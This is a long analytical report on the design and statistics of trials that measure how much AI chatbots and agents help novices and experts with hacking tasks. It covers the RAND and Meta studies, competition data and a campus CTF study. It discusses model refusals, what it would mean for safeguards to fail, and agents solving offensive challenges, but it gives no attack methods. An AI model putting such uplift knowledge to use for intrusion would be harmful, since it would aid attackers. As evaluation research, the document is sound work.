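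RAND's summary does not include an estimate of this loss. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would be a poor way to make one, because people who got further into a chain probably asked more questions, and more sensitive ones, and so met more refusals. The comparison could therefore make refusals look helpful. A better test would randomly assign participants to use the model with or without its safeguards. The difference between the groups would show how much the safeguards reduced uplift.

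Refusals may have contributed to the onboarding pattern. A model is more likely to explain a basic command than to help someone break into a computer, so models may have refused fewer questions early in an attack chain than later on. Campbell found that, among defensive tasks, models refused 22.7 per cent of requests about assessing vulnerabilities but none about analysing logs of computer activity. If refusals varied similarly in RAND's trial, the models may have been capable of more execution uplift than participants received.

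Refusals could also have affected the comparison between novices and technical participants. Technical participants may have used more of the vocabulary that triggers refusals, and novices may have been less able to continue after one. Either effect would have reduced that group's gain. Aguirre and colleagues' summary gives one refusal figure for both tiers, so readers cannot tell whether either effect occurred or which was larger.

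Refusals seem to have been less of an obstacle in at least one biology study. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet on computer-based biosecurity tasks. With safeguards active, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information, which could serve either research or harm. The contrast with RAND's trial is smaller than it first appears, because the two studies counted different things. In RAND's trial, 80 per cent of people with AI either met no refusals or needed fewer than three follow-ups.

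RAND's trial measured roughly the help people get from chatbots as companies normally offer them, whereas Meta's study used an unmoderated model. RAND's figures probably understate how much the same models could help if their safeguards failed.

### How the design compares with Meta's

| | Meta | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 Meta employees | 157 people |
| Lower skill group | People familiar with the terminal but without offensive security experience | Novices |
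| Upper skill group | People with professional, competition or certified hacking experience | Technical participants, some with a security background, but no expert hackers |
| Who used AI | Everyone, always in the second hour | Half of the participants, chosen at random |
| Comparison | The same person's earlier hour with a search engine | Other people without AI |
| Models | Llama 3 405B, unmoderated | Several, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which refused some requests |
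| Working time | One hour with AI and one without | Eight hours |
| Challenges | Two easy practice machines | Three attack chains, of which the harder ones defeated almost everyone |

RAND's random assignment avoids the practice effect that complicates Meta's results, but it uses participants less efficiently. Each of Meta's skill groups gave 31 results for each condition, all from the same 31 people. Each of RAND's tiers would have given about 39 for each condition, but from different people in each, so differences in talent could also affect the comparison. RAND therefore did not necessarily get more precise estimates for each skill group, even though it had two and a half times as many participants.

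The longer working time made RAND's trial a better test of learning. A beginner who spends 20 minutes having a chatbot explain the basics has used a third of a one-hour session, but in an eight-hour session those 20 minutes can save many times as much time later. An onboarding effect would therefore be easier to see in RAND's trial than in Meta's, even with the same model and the same people.

The RAND and Meta studies differ in the model, safeguards, time limit, targets and measure of success, as well as in the participants' skill. Any of these differences could explain a smaller gain from AI among Meta's experts than among RAND's novices. Even if the gain fell steadily from RAND's novices, through RAND's technical participants and Meta's novices, to Meta's experts, that would not be good evidence for skill-levelling. Only a trial that gave novices, technical participants and experts the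 same challenges and the same models could separate the effect of skill from the rest.

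## How to test whether one skill group gained more

Whether AI helped novices more than experts depends on the interaction, the difference between the two groups' uplifts. Written out in full, it is:

interaction = (novices with AI − novices without AI) − (experts with AI − experts without AI)

The novices' gain minus the experts' gain is positive if novices gained more, negative if experts did, and zero if both gained equally. On the easiest chain in RAND's trial, with technical participants in place of experts, novices gained 18 percentage points and technical participants gained 5, a difference of 13 points.

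The formula compares each group with its own control arm, so the experts' higher scores do not by themselves make their gain look larger or smaller. *Osteoarthritis subpopulations and implications for clinical trial design* warns that, in medical trials, a factor that predicts how patients fare does not necessarily change how well a treatment works. Similarly, hacking skill predicts success at hacking, but it is much harder to find out whether skill also changes the effect of AI.

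### Why separate tests of each group are not enough

Suppose a trial finds an uplift of 20 points among novices and 8 points among experts, each with a standard error of 8 points (roughly how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value). The novices' uplift is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and the experts' is not (p = 0.32), but this doesn't show that AI helped only the novices.

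But the gap between the groups is 12 points, and its standard error is larger than either group's because it combines the chance errors of both. To calculate it, researchers square the two standard errors, add the squares and take the square root, as the textbook chapter *Subgroup analysis and multiple outcomes* explains. Here that gives √(8² + 8²), or 11.3 points. A 12-point gap with that standard error has a p-value of 0.29, which is little evidence that the groups differ.

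Gelman and Stern (2006) made this point in the title of their paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Vanhove (2014) writes in *Assessing differences of significance* that even experienced researchers routinely make the mistake. It can happen even when the two p-values are far apart. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which most people would consider very strong evidence. If they came from two experiments of the same size and precision, the difference between the two effects would have a p-value of about 0.28.

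Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, measured how often testing each subgroup separately leads to a false conclusion. They simulated trials in which a treatment had the same effect in two subgroups. Separate tests wrongly suggested a difference in 7 to 66 per cent of the simulations, depending on whether the treatment had any effect overall. In most of these cases, the effect was significant in only one subgroup. A direct test of the interaction gave a false positive in 5 per cent of the simulations, the rate that a 0.05 threshold allows.

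Two non-significant results do not show that the groups gained equally. In Meta's study, the p-values were 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts, but Wan and colleagues report no test of the interaction, meaning the difference between the two effects. A rough test can be made from the two p-values by assuming that the estimates were about equally precise. It gives a p-value of about 0.37 if AI slowed the experts down and 0.65 if it sped them up. In both cases, we cannot tell from the study whether novices and experts responded differently.

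### How many people a trial needs

We can roughly estimate the uncertainty in RAND's 13-point gap by assuming, for illustration, that the trial had four arms of about 39 people each and that about 30 per cent of each arm finished the easiest chain.

The squared standard error of a completion rate p among n people is p(1 − p)/n. The interaction combines four such rates, so its standard error is:

√(4 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 39) ≈ 0.147, or about 15 percentage points

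The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 29 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from 16 points in favour of technical participants to 42 points in favour of novices.

A trial's power is its chance of finding a significant result when a real difference exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. That level of power requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, as Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). For a true gap of 13 points, the standard error would have to be 13/2.8, or about 4.6 points. That takes about 390 people in each of the four arms, or 1,560 in all, ten times as many as RAND recruited.

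The number of people the trial would need depends on the assumed completion rate, because chance variation is greatest when half the people succeed. It would need about 1,860 people at a rate of 50 per cent and about 670 at 10 per cent. Even 670 is more than four times RAND's number.

Under the original assumptions, a trial of RAND's size would have only a 14 per cent chance of detecting a true 13-point gap. An observed gap would have to be at least 29 points, more than twice the true one, to be significant, and the significant gaps in favour of novices would average about 36 points. If several small trials test for skill-levelling and only the significant results attract attention, readers will greatly overestimate how much more novices gain.

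Low power also makes a significant result less convincing. Burke et al. (2015) point out that readers need to estimate how likely a subgroup difference was before the trial. If 1,000 trials each had 14 per cent power and 100 of them looked for a difference that really exists, they would find about 14 of the real differences and, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, report about 45 false ones. About a quarter of the significant results would be right. If real differences existed in half of the trials, about three quarters would be right. Skill-levelling in other kinds of work is a reason to choose a higher starting estimate for hacking, but how much higher is a matter of judgement.

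Detecting an interaction takes a large sample for two reasons. When all four arms are equal in size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average uplift over everyone. Interactions also tend to be smaller than average effects. Gelman takes half the size of the average effect as a reasonable default. Detecting an interaction of that size takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Brookes and colleagues found that interactions less than a fifth of the average effect need at least 100 times as many.

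The 13-point interaction in RAND's results is large by this standard. It is slightly larger than the average uplift on the easiest chain, which is 11.5 points if the tiers were equal in size. Detecting the interaction would take about three times as many people as detecting the average uplift. If the true interaction were half the average uplift, or about 6 points, a trial with the same completion rate would need about 8,000 people to detect it.

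### Points, ratios and odds

Researchers also have to choose whether to compare the groups' relative or absolute gains. The rise from 32 to 39 phases among Meta's novices, out of a possible 124, is a relative gain of 22 per cent but an absolute gain of less than 6 percentage points.

The choice can even change which group appears to have gained more, as these invented results show.

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Success rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
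|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 25% | 15 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Experts | 50% | 70% | 20 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

Experts gained more in percentage points, but novices gained more as a ratio. The last column uses odds, the number of successes for each failure, and novices gained more on this scale too. Many studies analyse yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, a statistical model that works with odds. For these results, it would give a positive interaction, although the interaction in percentage points is −5. Uri Simonsohn discusses this problem in a 2017 post on the blog Data Colada, which describes a much-cited economics paper about it.

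Percentage points are more useful for estimating harm, because they show how many more people succeed out of every 100 who try. Ratios show the growth in the number of successful attackers, which may matter to someone comparing this year's incidents with last year's. Readers can calculate either if researchers publish the completion rate in all four arms.

Even without those rates, readers can check how far RAND's result depends on the scale. Technical participants could have gained more as a ratio only if their completion rate without AI was less than about 28 per cent of the novices' rate, which is implausible for the more skilled group. The comparison of odds is less certain. For example, if the completion rate rose from 93 to 98 per cent for technical participants and from 30 to 48 per cent for novices, the odds of completion would have multiplied by 3.7 for technical participants and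 2.2 for novices.

In Meta's study, novices completed more phases with AI and experts completed fewer, so the interaction has the same direction on both scales. Its size in points is less clear because Wan and colleagues report the experts' change only as a 6 per cent fall. Experts could have completed at most 124 phases in either hour, so the fall was at most about 6 points, and the interaction is between 6 and 12 points.

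Comparing times has the same problem. Meta's novices saved about nine minutes on each comparable phase, and its experts saved under two. An expert who needs only ten minutes for a phase can hardly save nine of them, so a comparison in minutes favours whichever group was slower to begin with. RAND's figures of 2.2 and 1.4 times faster avoid this because they are ratios, but they don't show which group saved more hours.

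### Floor and ceiling effects

A task provides little information about uplift if almost everyone fails or solves it. A task hard enough to measure uplift in experts may be too hard for almost all novices, and one easy enough for novices may be too easy for experts. Task difficulty can therefore create or hide a difference in measured uplift between the two groups.

In the next table, which uses invented figures, AI helps everyone equally in the sense that it multiplies each person's odds of success by 2.7 on every task.

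| Task | Novices | Experts | Group that gains more, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% → 73% (+23) | 88% → 95% (+7) | Novices |
| Medium | 18% → 38% (+20) | 62% → 82% (+20) | Neither |
| Hard | 5% → 12% (+7) | 27% → 50% (+23) | Experts |

A trial that used only the easy task would find that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, while one that used only the hard task would find that AI widens it. Each result would be true of its task but misleading about hacking in general. RAND's figures on its easiest chain resemble the top row, so the gap there may be partly a ceiling effect.

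The harder chains in RAND's trial illustrate the problem with a task that nearly everyone fails. If one person in each arm of 39 had finished, the uplift would be zero for both skill groups, and so would the interaction. The standard error would also shrink, to about 5 points, because results hardly vary when nearly everyone fails. This result would only show that the task was too hard for both groups, but a reader could mistake it for good evidence that skill makes no difference, because the estimate of zero would have a margin of error of only 10 points.

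Within the same task, some phases can be too hard for one group to show improvement, and others too easy for the other group to show it. None of Meta's novices completed privilege escalation in either hour, so a small improvement in their abilities would not have shown up in that phase. Experts may have had little room to improve at reconnaissance on an easy machine. An overall count of phases combines these phases with the informative ones, which makes any real difference between the groups look smaller.

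### Timing only the people who finish

Measuring completion times only for participants who finished, as RAND did for its speed figures, can also distort the estimated interaction between skill and AI access. In one skill group more than the other, AI may help people finish who otherwise wouldn't have.

Averaging only the times of people who finish can make AI seem to help experts much more than novices, even when it helps both equally. Suppose AI halves the time that everyone needs, and a trial lasts eight hours. Without AI, five novices would need 3, 5, 7, 12 and 14 hours, so only three finish, in an average of 5 hours. With AI, all five finish, but the average now includes the two slowest and falls only to 4.1 hours, so novices appear to be 1.2 times faster. Five experts who would need 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours without AI all finish in both conditions. Their average falls from 4 hours to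 2, so they appear to be twice as fast.

The median, the time of the middle person, avoids the problem here because it can include people who ran out of time. With AI, the median falls from 7 hours to 3.5 for novices and from 4 to 2 for experts, so both groups are twice as fast. The median works only if more than half of each arm finishes. On tasks that most people fail, a survival method such as the log-rank test Meta used is a better choice.

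The true gap in speed between RAND's tiers could therefore be wider or narrower than 2.2 versus 1.4. To find out which, researchers would need to know how many people in each arm finished and how long the others kept trying.

### Practice effects when AI always comes second

Because Meta's volunteers always used AI second, each group's measured gain includes the effect of an hour's practice. Practice disappears from the interaction only if both groups benefit from it equally. Otherwise:

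measured interaction = true interaction + (novices' practice gain − experts' practice gain)

Suppose AI adds 10 points for both groups, while an hour's practice adds 8 points for novices and 2 for experts, who have less to learn from it. The study would measure gains of 18 and 12 points and report an interaction of 6 points, all of it due to practice.

A small practice effect could explain the novices' gain in Meta's trial. They completed seven more phases in total, which would happen if seven of the 31 novices got one phase further because they were warmed up. Practice cannot explain why experts completed fewer phases in the AI hour, but tiredness could, and it may have affected novices too.

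### Better designs and what they cost

Paskov and colleagues collected many remedies from the researchers they interviewed, and warn that none is free.

Randomising the order of the conditions is the simplest way to deal with practice. In the example above, people who used AI second would show gains of 18 points in one skill group and 12 in the other. People who used it first would show gains of 2 and 8, because practice now helps their session without AI. The average in each skill group is 10 points, which is correct. IARPA (2025), a US intelligence research agency, describes a similar experiment on whether defenders can exploit attackers' cognitive biases. Its 34 participants attacked a simulated network in two one-hour sessions, one of which was pseudo-randomly chosen to contain the trigger for a bias. The researchers surveyed participants' hacking skills beforehand and varied the missions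 to limit learning.

Testing the same people with and without AI also reduces the number of participants a trial needs. If their results in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.5, a trial could detect RAND's 13-point gap with about 390 people instead of 1,560. But each person would have to give twice as much time, and the trial would need two equally difficult sets of tasks. What people learned in the first session could also affect their results in the second. If an hour with AI raised novices' scores in the next session by 12 points and an hour without it raised them by only 8, the trial would underestimate their uplift by 2 points. A longer break between sessions would not fix this, because people would retain what they learned. When researchers expect AI to teach people a lot, separate AI and control arms are safer.

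To avoid floor and ceiling effects, a trial needs tasks of graded difficulty, so that each group attempts at least some that it solves about half the time. This means longer sessions, more challenges to build, and time spent on tasks that turn out to be useless for one of the groups. Pilot studies can identify those tasks but use up people who could have taken part in the trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested piloting with AI agents. Agents can reveal design flaws cheaply but may not find the same things difficult as people do. Other interviewees proposed that organisations build shared libraries of tasks, and Aguirre and colleagues also recommend standard benchmarks for uplift in hacking. Sharing spreads the work of building tasks, but researchers may settle on tasks that are easy to score instead of ones that resemble real attacks. Published solutions could also appear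 in search results and in the training data of later models.

Giving partial credit for each phase, as Meta did, captures the progress of people who do not finish, but someone has to check the logs and decide how much each phase counts. If every phase counts equally, four novices who each complete only reconnaissance together score as much as one who takes over the machine. Phases completed by the same person are also not independent evidence. If results on the four phases had a correlation of 0.5 within each person, Meta's 124 possible phases would carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation would make the estimates look more precise than they were.

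A skill test before the trial would sort people into groups more accurately than self-reports like those Meta used. If a fifth of the people in each of two equal groups belonged in the other, a true gap of 13 points would shrink to about 8, and the number of people needed to detect it would rise from 1,560 to about 4,300. Researchers can also analyze the test scores directly, which preserves differences in skill within each group. The test has to come before anyone uses AI, so a competition team's final rank would not work. Testing takes time, may put off busy professionals and gives novices some practice. A short test may also measure skill at puzzles better than skill at breaking into real networks.

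Researchers who randomise AI access within each skill group can also stratify by experience with chatbots, as some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees did. Each further split leaves fewer people in each arm of a subgroup, and *Osteoarthritis subpopulations and implications for clinical trial design* advises planning the sample around the smallest subgroup.

Pre-registration means publishing the analysis plan before collecting data. For this question, the plan should name the skill groups, the task, the outcome, the scale and the test of the interaction. Without a plan, researchers could run 18 tests by combining three attack chains, three outcomes (completion, phases and time) and two scales. If the tests were independent and no real difference existed, the chance of at least one significant result would be 60 per cent. In practice the tests would overlap, which lowers that figure, but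 it would remain well above 5 per cent. Pre-registration costs almost no money, but it reduces flexibility. Researchers have to choose the main task before they know whether it will be too hard, and treat any unexpected finding as a hypothesis for the next trial.

No single trial is likely to be large enough. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Pooling ten trials of RAND's size would provide the 1,560 people in the example above. Each trial should contribute its own estimate of the interaction, because comparing one trial's novices with another's experts would mix the effect of skill with other differences between the trials. The trials would also need similar tasks and definitions of skill, which limits what each team can study. Some results may never be available, because the researchers did not expect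 to publish three of the 16 studies, for commercial or security reasons. The models would also change while the trials were running, so by the time all ten were complete, the pooled estimate would partly describe chatbots that people no longer used.

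## Why AI help may narrow or widen the skill gap

Meta's and RAND's trials were too small to show whether novices or experts gain more from AI help, and there are reasons to expect either result. A model might help novices more because it supplies knowledge that experts already have, or it might help experts more because they know how to use it. Hacking competitions provide some evidence on both ideas, but none of it comes from a randomised trial.

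### The case for novices gaining more

The best-known evidence for skill-levelling comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023), in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support workers whose company was gradually introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled workers improved by 34 per cent, while the most experienced and skilled workers hardly improved. The economists suggest that the assistant had learned the best workers' habits from past conversations, and that its suggested replies spread those habits to everyone else.

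Something similar could happen in hacking. Beginners often don't know which tool to use or how to read its output. A model that supplies this knowledge would help them a lot, but would add little for professionals, who already have it. However, customer-support problems recur, and the company had an archive of good answers to them. Neither a hacker facing an unfamiliar system nor the model has such an archive.

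Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested non-experts on defensive security tasks. Thirty-four people sorted phishing emails from legitimate ones, and 24 looked for intrusions in records of network traffic. With AI help, participants raised fewer false alarms in the first task and missed fewer intrusions in the second. The researchers also saw signs that people learned from the AI and kept some of the benefit when they worked alone. However, each person judged only three emails or two traffic samples with the AI, and the study had no experts for comparison. Participants also tended to accept the AI's confident answers whether or not they were correct, which is a reason to doubt that novices always gain most.

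### The case for experts gaining more

The opposing view is that experts benefit more from a model's answers because they already understand the problem. They ask more precise questions, notice wrong answers and know which leads to follow. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (2026) likewise says that AI can shorten research and coding, but that the operator still has to "choose the path" and decide whether a result is valid.

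Both accounts can be true of the same model. Suppose a chatbot gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time at each step. A novice cannot recognise a wrong answer, so fails whenever the chatbot gives one. An expert always recognises a wrong answer and asks once more, which raises the chance of success at each step to 96 per cent. Suppose that without AI, the novice has a 30 per cent chance of success at each step and the expert has a 70 per cent chance.

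| Task | Novice | Expert | Who gains more, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30% → 80% (+50) | 70% → 96% (+26) | Novice |
| Five steps | 0% → 33% (+33) | 17% → 82% (+65) | Expert |

On the one-step task, the information the chatbot supplies matters most, and the novice has more to gain from it. The ability to catch errors matters more on the five-step task, because a single unnoticed error makes the whole attempt fail. Skill-levelling predicts that AI narrows the gap on easy tasks, where the model can supply the answer and experts would mostly have succeeded without it. The rival account predicts that AI widens the gap on hard tasks, where the model is often wrong and the user has to catch its mistakes. Neither group gains on a task where the model fails completely.

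### The NeuroGrid contest

Hack The Box's three-day contest of November 2025, called NeuroGrid, had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. The comparison of its 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams leaves out teams that never attempted a challenge. For each challenge, the company divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human teams that did, and then averaged the ratios. For speed, it compared the median times of teams that solved each challenge. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* (2026) gives these results:

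| Teams compared, by final rank | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The AI teams' advantage in solving challenges shrank towards the top of the rankings, while their advantage in speed grew. Journalists drew opposite conclusions. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* emphasised that the solve-rate advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. SecurityBrief UK's headline was that AI "boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies". Hack The Box encouraged both readings by announcing in its press release that AI "levels the playing field", and also that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower while elite ones were 312 per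 cent faster.

The AI teams' solve-rate advantage shrinks partly because it is measured as a ratio. If the best human teams solve half the challenges, no AI team can do more than twice as well, so a ratio of 3.2 is impossible among the best teams. The gap changes less in percentage points. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27 per cent of the challenges and human teams 16 per cent, a gap of 11 points. About 73 per cent of AI teams and 46 per cent of human teams solved at least one. Counting the others as zero gives averages of about 20 and 7 per cent for all teams, a gap of 12 points before rounding.

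The AI teams' lead over human teams was probably much wider at the top in percentage points, even though it was smaller as a ratio. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that came fifth among the AI entries with 84 per cent of the flags. If the top 5 per cent of AI teams averaged about 85 per cent, a ratio of 1.69 would put the top human teams at about 50 per cent, or 35 points lower. This estimate is rough because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages.

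Teams that solved nothing also account for much of the 3.2 figure. The ratio of the averages is 2.7 for all teams. It falls to 1.7, about the same as Hack The Box's figure for the top 5 per cent, when teams with no solves are left out. Many of the human teams with no solves may have looked at one challenge and given up. AI entrants had to connect an agent to the contest's systems before they could start, which probably discouraged casual entrants.

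The speed results are even less certain for weaker teams. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 1.4 times faster overall, but Help Net Security describes them as marginally slower. Like RAND's figures, these cover only those who finished, so AI can look slower if it helps weak teams solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, because their slow times are then counted. The 12.5 per cent slowdown among lower-performing AI teams is therefore poor evidence that AI hindered novices.

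The results by difficulty do not fit either account well. AI teams solved the very easy challenges at 2.4 times the human rate, the medium ones at 3.89 times and the hard ones at 2.97 times. Every AI team failed the same three challenges, and the best AI team solved 32 of the 36, while the best human team solved them all. Some challenges were therefore too hard for the agents of late 2025, but these results do not show whether experts or novices gained more from using those agents.

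### What final rank measures

In NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box calls a controlled comparison, teams chose whether to use AI, and the company inferred their skill from final rank. If an agent lifts a weak hacker into the top 5 per cent, that person counts as an elite AI user. Their success then looks like evidence that AI helps elite teams, and it is missing from the lower tier's results, where it would have been one of the best examples of AI helping a beginner.

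The company's names for two of the tiers add to the confusion, because neither tier is based on how long anyone had worked in security. The "early career" tier consists of all teams, including the elite ones, and the "mid career" tier is the top 25 per cent. The elite tier also has only six teams on the AI side, which is 5 per cent of 120.

An AI team's rank may have had little to do with its members' hacking skill. According to 0ca, the AI teams competed in an AI-only event while human teams played a separate version. He mostly started the agents, watched for them to stop and prompted them to try again, though he worked more interactively on five challenges. He began by running a free model on six computers, which solved eight challenges, and later moved on to stronger models. He waited until the last day to try OpenAI's Codex, both to save money and because he did not expect AI to solve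 hard challenges. Codex solved four more, two of them hard. With a larger budget or higher expectations of the models, he might have ranked higher without more hacking skill.

Running agents in parallel also makes the speed comparison hard to interpret. A human team can work on only as many challenges at once as it has members, whereas an agent's operator can rent more computers to run more agents. Part of the elite AI teams' fourfold advantage may come from how many agents they ran, or how early they used the best models.

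Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training, so it has a commercial interest in how companies interpret these results. It advises employers to train beginners, who cannot check AI output, and to invest in keeping their experts, whom AI makes faster. Its commercial interest is a reason to assess the figures separately from this advice, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Organisers can ask participants about their skill beforehand instead of judging it by final rank. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, a six-week contest in late 2025 that Hack The Box co-sponsored, required anyone who wanted a prize to complete a survey before the event, partly to measure uplift. Participants worked alone or guided an agent, depending on the scenario.

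### Agents in the top teams of 2026

Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, seems at first to support the rival account. Agents had accounts on 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25 (68 per cent) and 16 of the next 75 (21 per cent). The other 21 teams finished outside the top 100. The company had advertised a field of more than 1,000 teams, and if that many competed, about 2 per cent of those outside the top 100 had an agent account.

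Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help. This shows who adopts AI, but is little evidence of who benefits from it. Hack The Box accepts that the association does not prove that agents improved performance.

Agents earned only 4.6 per cent of the points. They held 2.7 per cent of registered accounts, so an average agent account scored about 1.7 times as much as an average account. But most agents in the top 100 were on strong teams, whose human members probably scored well above average too. It would be fairer to compare agents with their own teammates.

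Teams without agent accounts were not a control group either, because the contest rules let every team use AI as a "co-pilot" to write scripts, interpret data and suggest ideas. Fully autonomous solving was outside the event's scope. A novice team that relied on a chatbot throughout would have had no agent account, so the contest can't show whether weaker teams rarely used AI or whether their use was just less visible.

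### How students used AI in a live competition

Records of what people typed show in more detail how skill affects the use of AI. Researchers from IBM and William & Mary, a university in Virginia, collected such records at a 24-hour campus competition. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates. They worked on 17 new challenges with a chat assistant that offered three Claude models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* analyses 2,299 messages from 38 participants. The study can show how people with different skills used the same assistant, but it cannot measure uplift because everyone could use AI and there was no control group.

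Before the contest, 80 per cent of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but their most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this". What happened next depended on their skill at hacking and their skill with AI, which the researchers scored separately. They based the hacking score on participants' ratings of their own knowledge in each field, and the AI score on how many security challenges participants had already solved with AI.

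People with high AI scores used recognised prompting techniques, such as working through a problem in stages, in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for people with low scores. High scorers also succeeded at 62 per cent of the tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27 per cent for low scorers. Less experienced users met more AI errors and 91 per cent of the refusals. One refusal came after a participant bluntly asked for a target's social security number. RAND's trial did not settle whether refusals hold back novices or technical participants more. In this contest, they mostly affected people new to using AI for security work, who were not necessarily new to hacking.

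Hacking knowledge helped in a different way, by improving what players told the model. The challenge author reviewed a sample of conversations and found that knowledgeable players shared their suspicions and useful evidence. One high-scoring team, for example, pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Players who knew less gave the model little information and then spent a long time pursuing its first wrong idea.

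Experts' advantage seems to have come more from what they told the AI and which direction they chose than from catching its errors before acting on them. In the records, participants typically ran a suggested command and reported the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of suggested commands after reviewing them. Even people with high scores for both hacking and AI usually ran commands first and looked at the output afterwards. A bad command wastes only a little time in a practice contest, but an attacker who wants to avoid detection has more reason to check first.

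Teams also differed in when they handed work to the AI. Higher-scoring teams tended to delegate whole challenges early, presumably to collect the easy points, and then divided the harder challenges into smaller tasks. Lower-scoring teams started with specific questions and handed over more as time went on, so they gave the AI the most freedom on the problems where it was most likely to need direction.

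### Answer shopping and learning

Some beginners kept asking for the answer. Among the teams with the lowest scores and least hacking knowledge, 23 per cent of requests to solve a whole challenge were immediately followed by another request to solve the same one. The researchers call this "answer shopping" and compare it to playing a slot machine, since each attempt takes little effort and might work. These users usually stayed in the same conversation, so the model's earlier mistakes could influence its next attempt.

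It is unclear how well the tactic worked. The researchers give it a success rate of 13 per cent, about half the 27 per cent for novices overall, but their appendix defines the same 13 per cent as the share of attempts that ended in failure. Either way, beginners who only repeat a request are relying on the model to solve the whole challenge.

Other beginners used the assistant as a teacher. User 21, for example, reported no experience in any field of hacking. They repeatedly asked for explanations, used what they learned to set the AI new tasks, and solved several challenges, finishing with the second-highest score among people without experience. Afterwards, they said the AI had helped them solve challenges they could not have solved otherwise, but their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask. One of the Atlantic Council's participants made the same complaint about ChatGPT in 2023.

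User 21's experience fits what skill-levelling predicts, but it is one case, and without a control group nobody can tell how they would have done with a search engine. People who persist and ask good questions also tend to do well without AI.

### AI skill as a separate ability

Most comparisons of novices and experts treat skill as a single scale, but the campus study suggests that a hacking novice who is good at using AI may do much better than one who is not. Of the participants with low hacking scores and high AI scores, 64 per cent achieved medium or high results, and 91 per cent solved more than one challenge. Of those with low scores on both, 85 per cent solved one challenge or none.

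The researchers also report that two of the three participants with good hacking knowledge but little AI experience solved at most one challenge. Three people are too few to show that hacking knowledge is useless without AI skill. The group sizes also appear inconsistent. The 64 and 91 per cent figures are possible only if at least 11 people had low hacking scores and high AI scores. Only 19 participants had high AI scores, so at most eight could have scored high on both. But 19 participants had high hacking scores, so at least 11 should have had good hacking knowledge and little AI experience, not three. The researchers may have grouped people differently for this comparison.

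Another weakness of the AI score is that somebody who has solved more than ten security challenges with AI has practised hacking as well as prompting. They may rate their own knowledge as low and still know more than a true beginner. The difference between 62 and 27 per cent could therefore reflect hidden hacking experience, persistence or general technical ability. A better test of AI skill would use tasks unrelated to security.

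Differences in skill at using AI could make experts appear to gain more than novices in one trial and less in another. They might also explain why some of Meta's experts found a chatbot more tiring than helpful in 2024, when few people had much practice using one.

### Agents against the human teams

While the students competed, the researchers ran AI agents on the same challenges with the same three Claude models. They paired each model with each of four frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, and gave every combination up to three attempts per challenge. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points and would have come second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in computing. Two other combinations would have come third and fifth.

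The researchers conclude that the people were often the bottleneck, because agents that wrote their own prompts did better than most teams using the same models. If so, AI could narrow the skill gap by directing itself. But the students' assistant was not designed to solve challenges on its own, and the agents' results depended heavily on their frameworks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best framework solved 12 of the 17 challenges and the worst solved three. Some of the gap between agents and students may therefore have come from better software rather than the students' poor prompts.

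Expert help still improved the best agent's score. Its developers returned to the five challenges it had failed, gave it occasional help, and solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, above every human team. On one of the two, the agent had used its whole budget trying to open a program that needed a graphical display on a computer without one. A person experienced in taking programs apart told it to study the code instead and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. The comparison with the students is unfair, because the developers had a second chance and knew where the agent had failed. No beginner tried to give the same help, so it isn't clear how much expertise the two extra solves required.

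### Which account fits which outcome

Skill-levelling fits best when the measure is whether people complete easier tasks. Meta's and RAND's trials both lean that way, though not significantly, and the campus study shows a plausible mechanism. The effect should be strongest where a model can do nearly all the work. Anthropic entered Claude in an invitation-only contest that Airbnb held in June 2025 for about 180 teams from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. During that first hour, a beginner who only started Claude would have ranked alongside some of the best teams.

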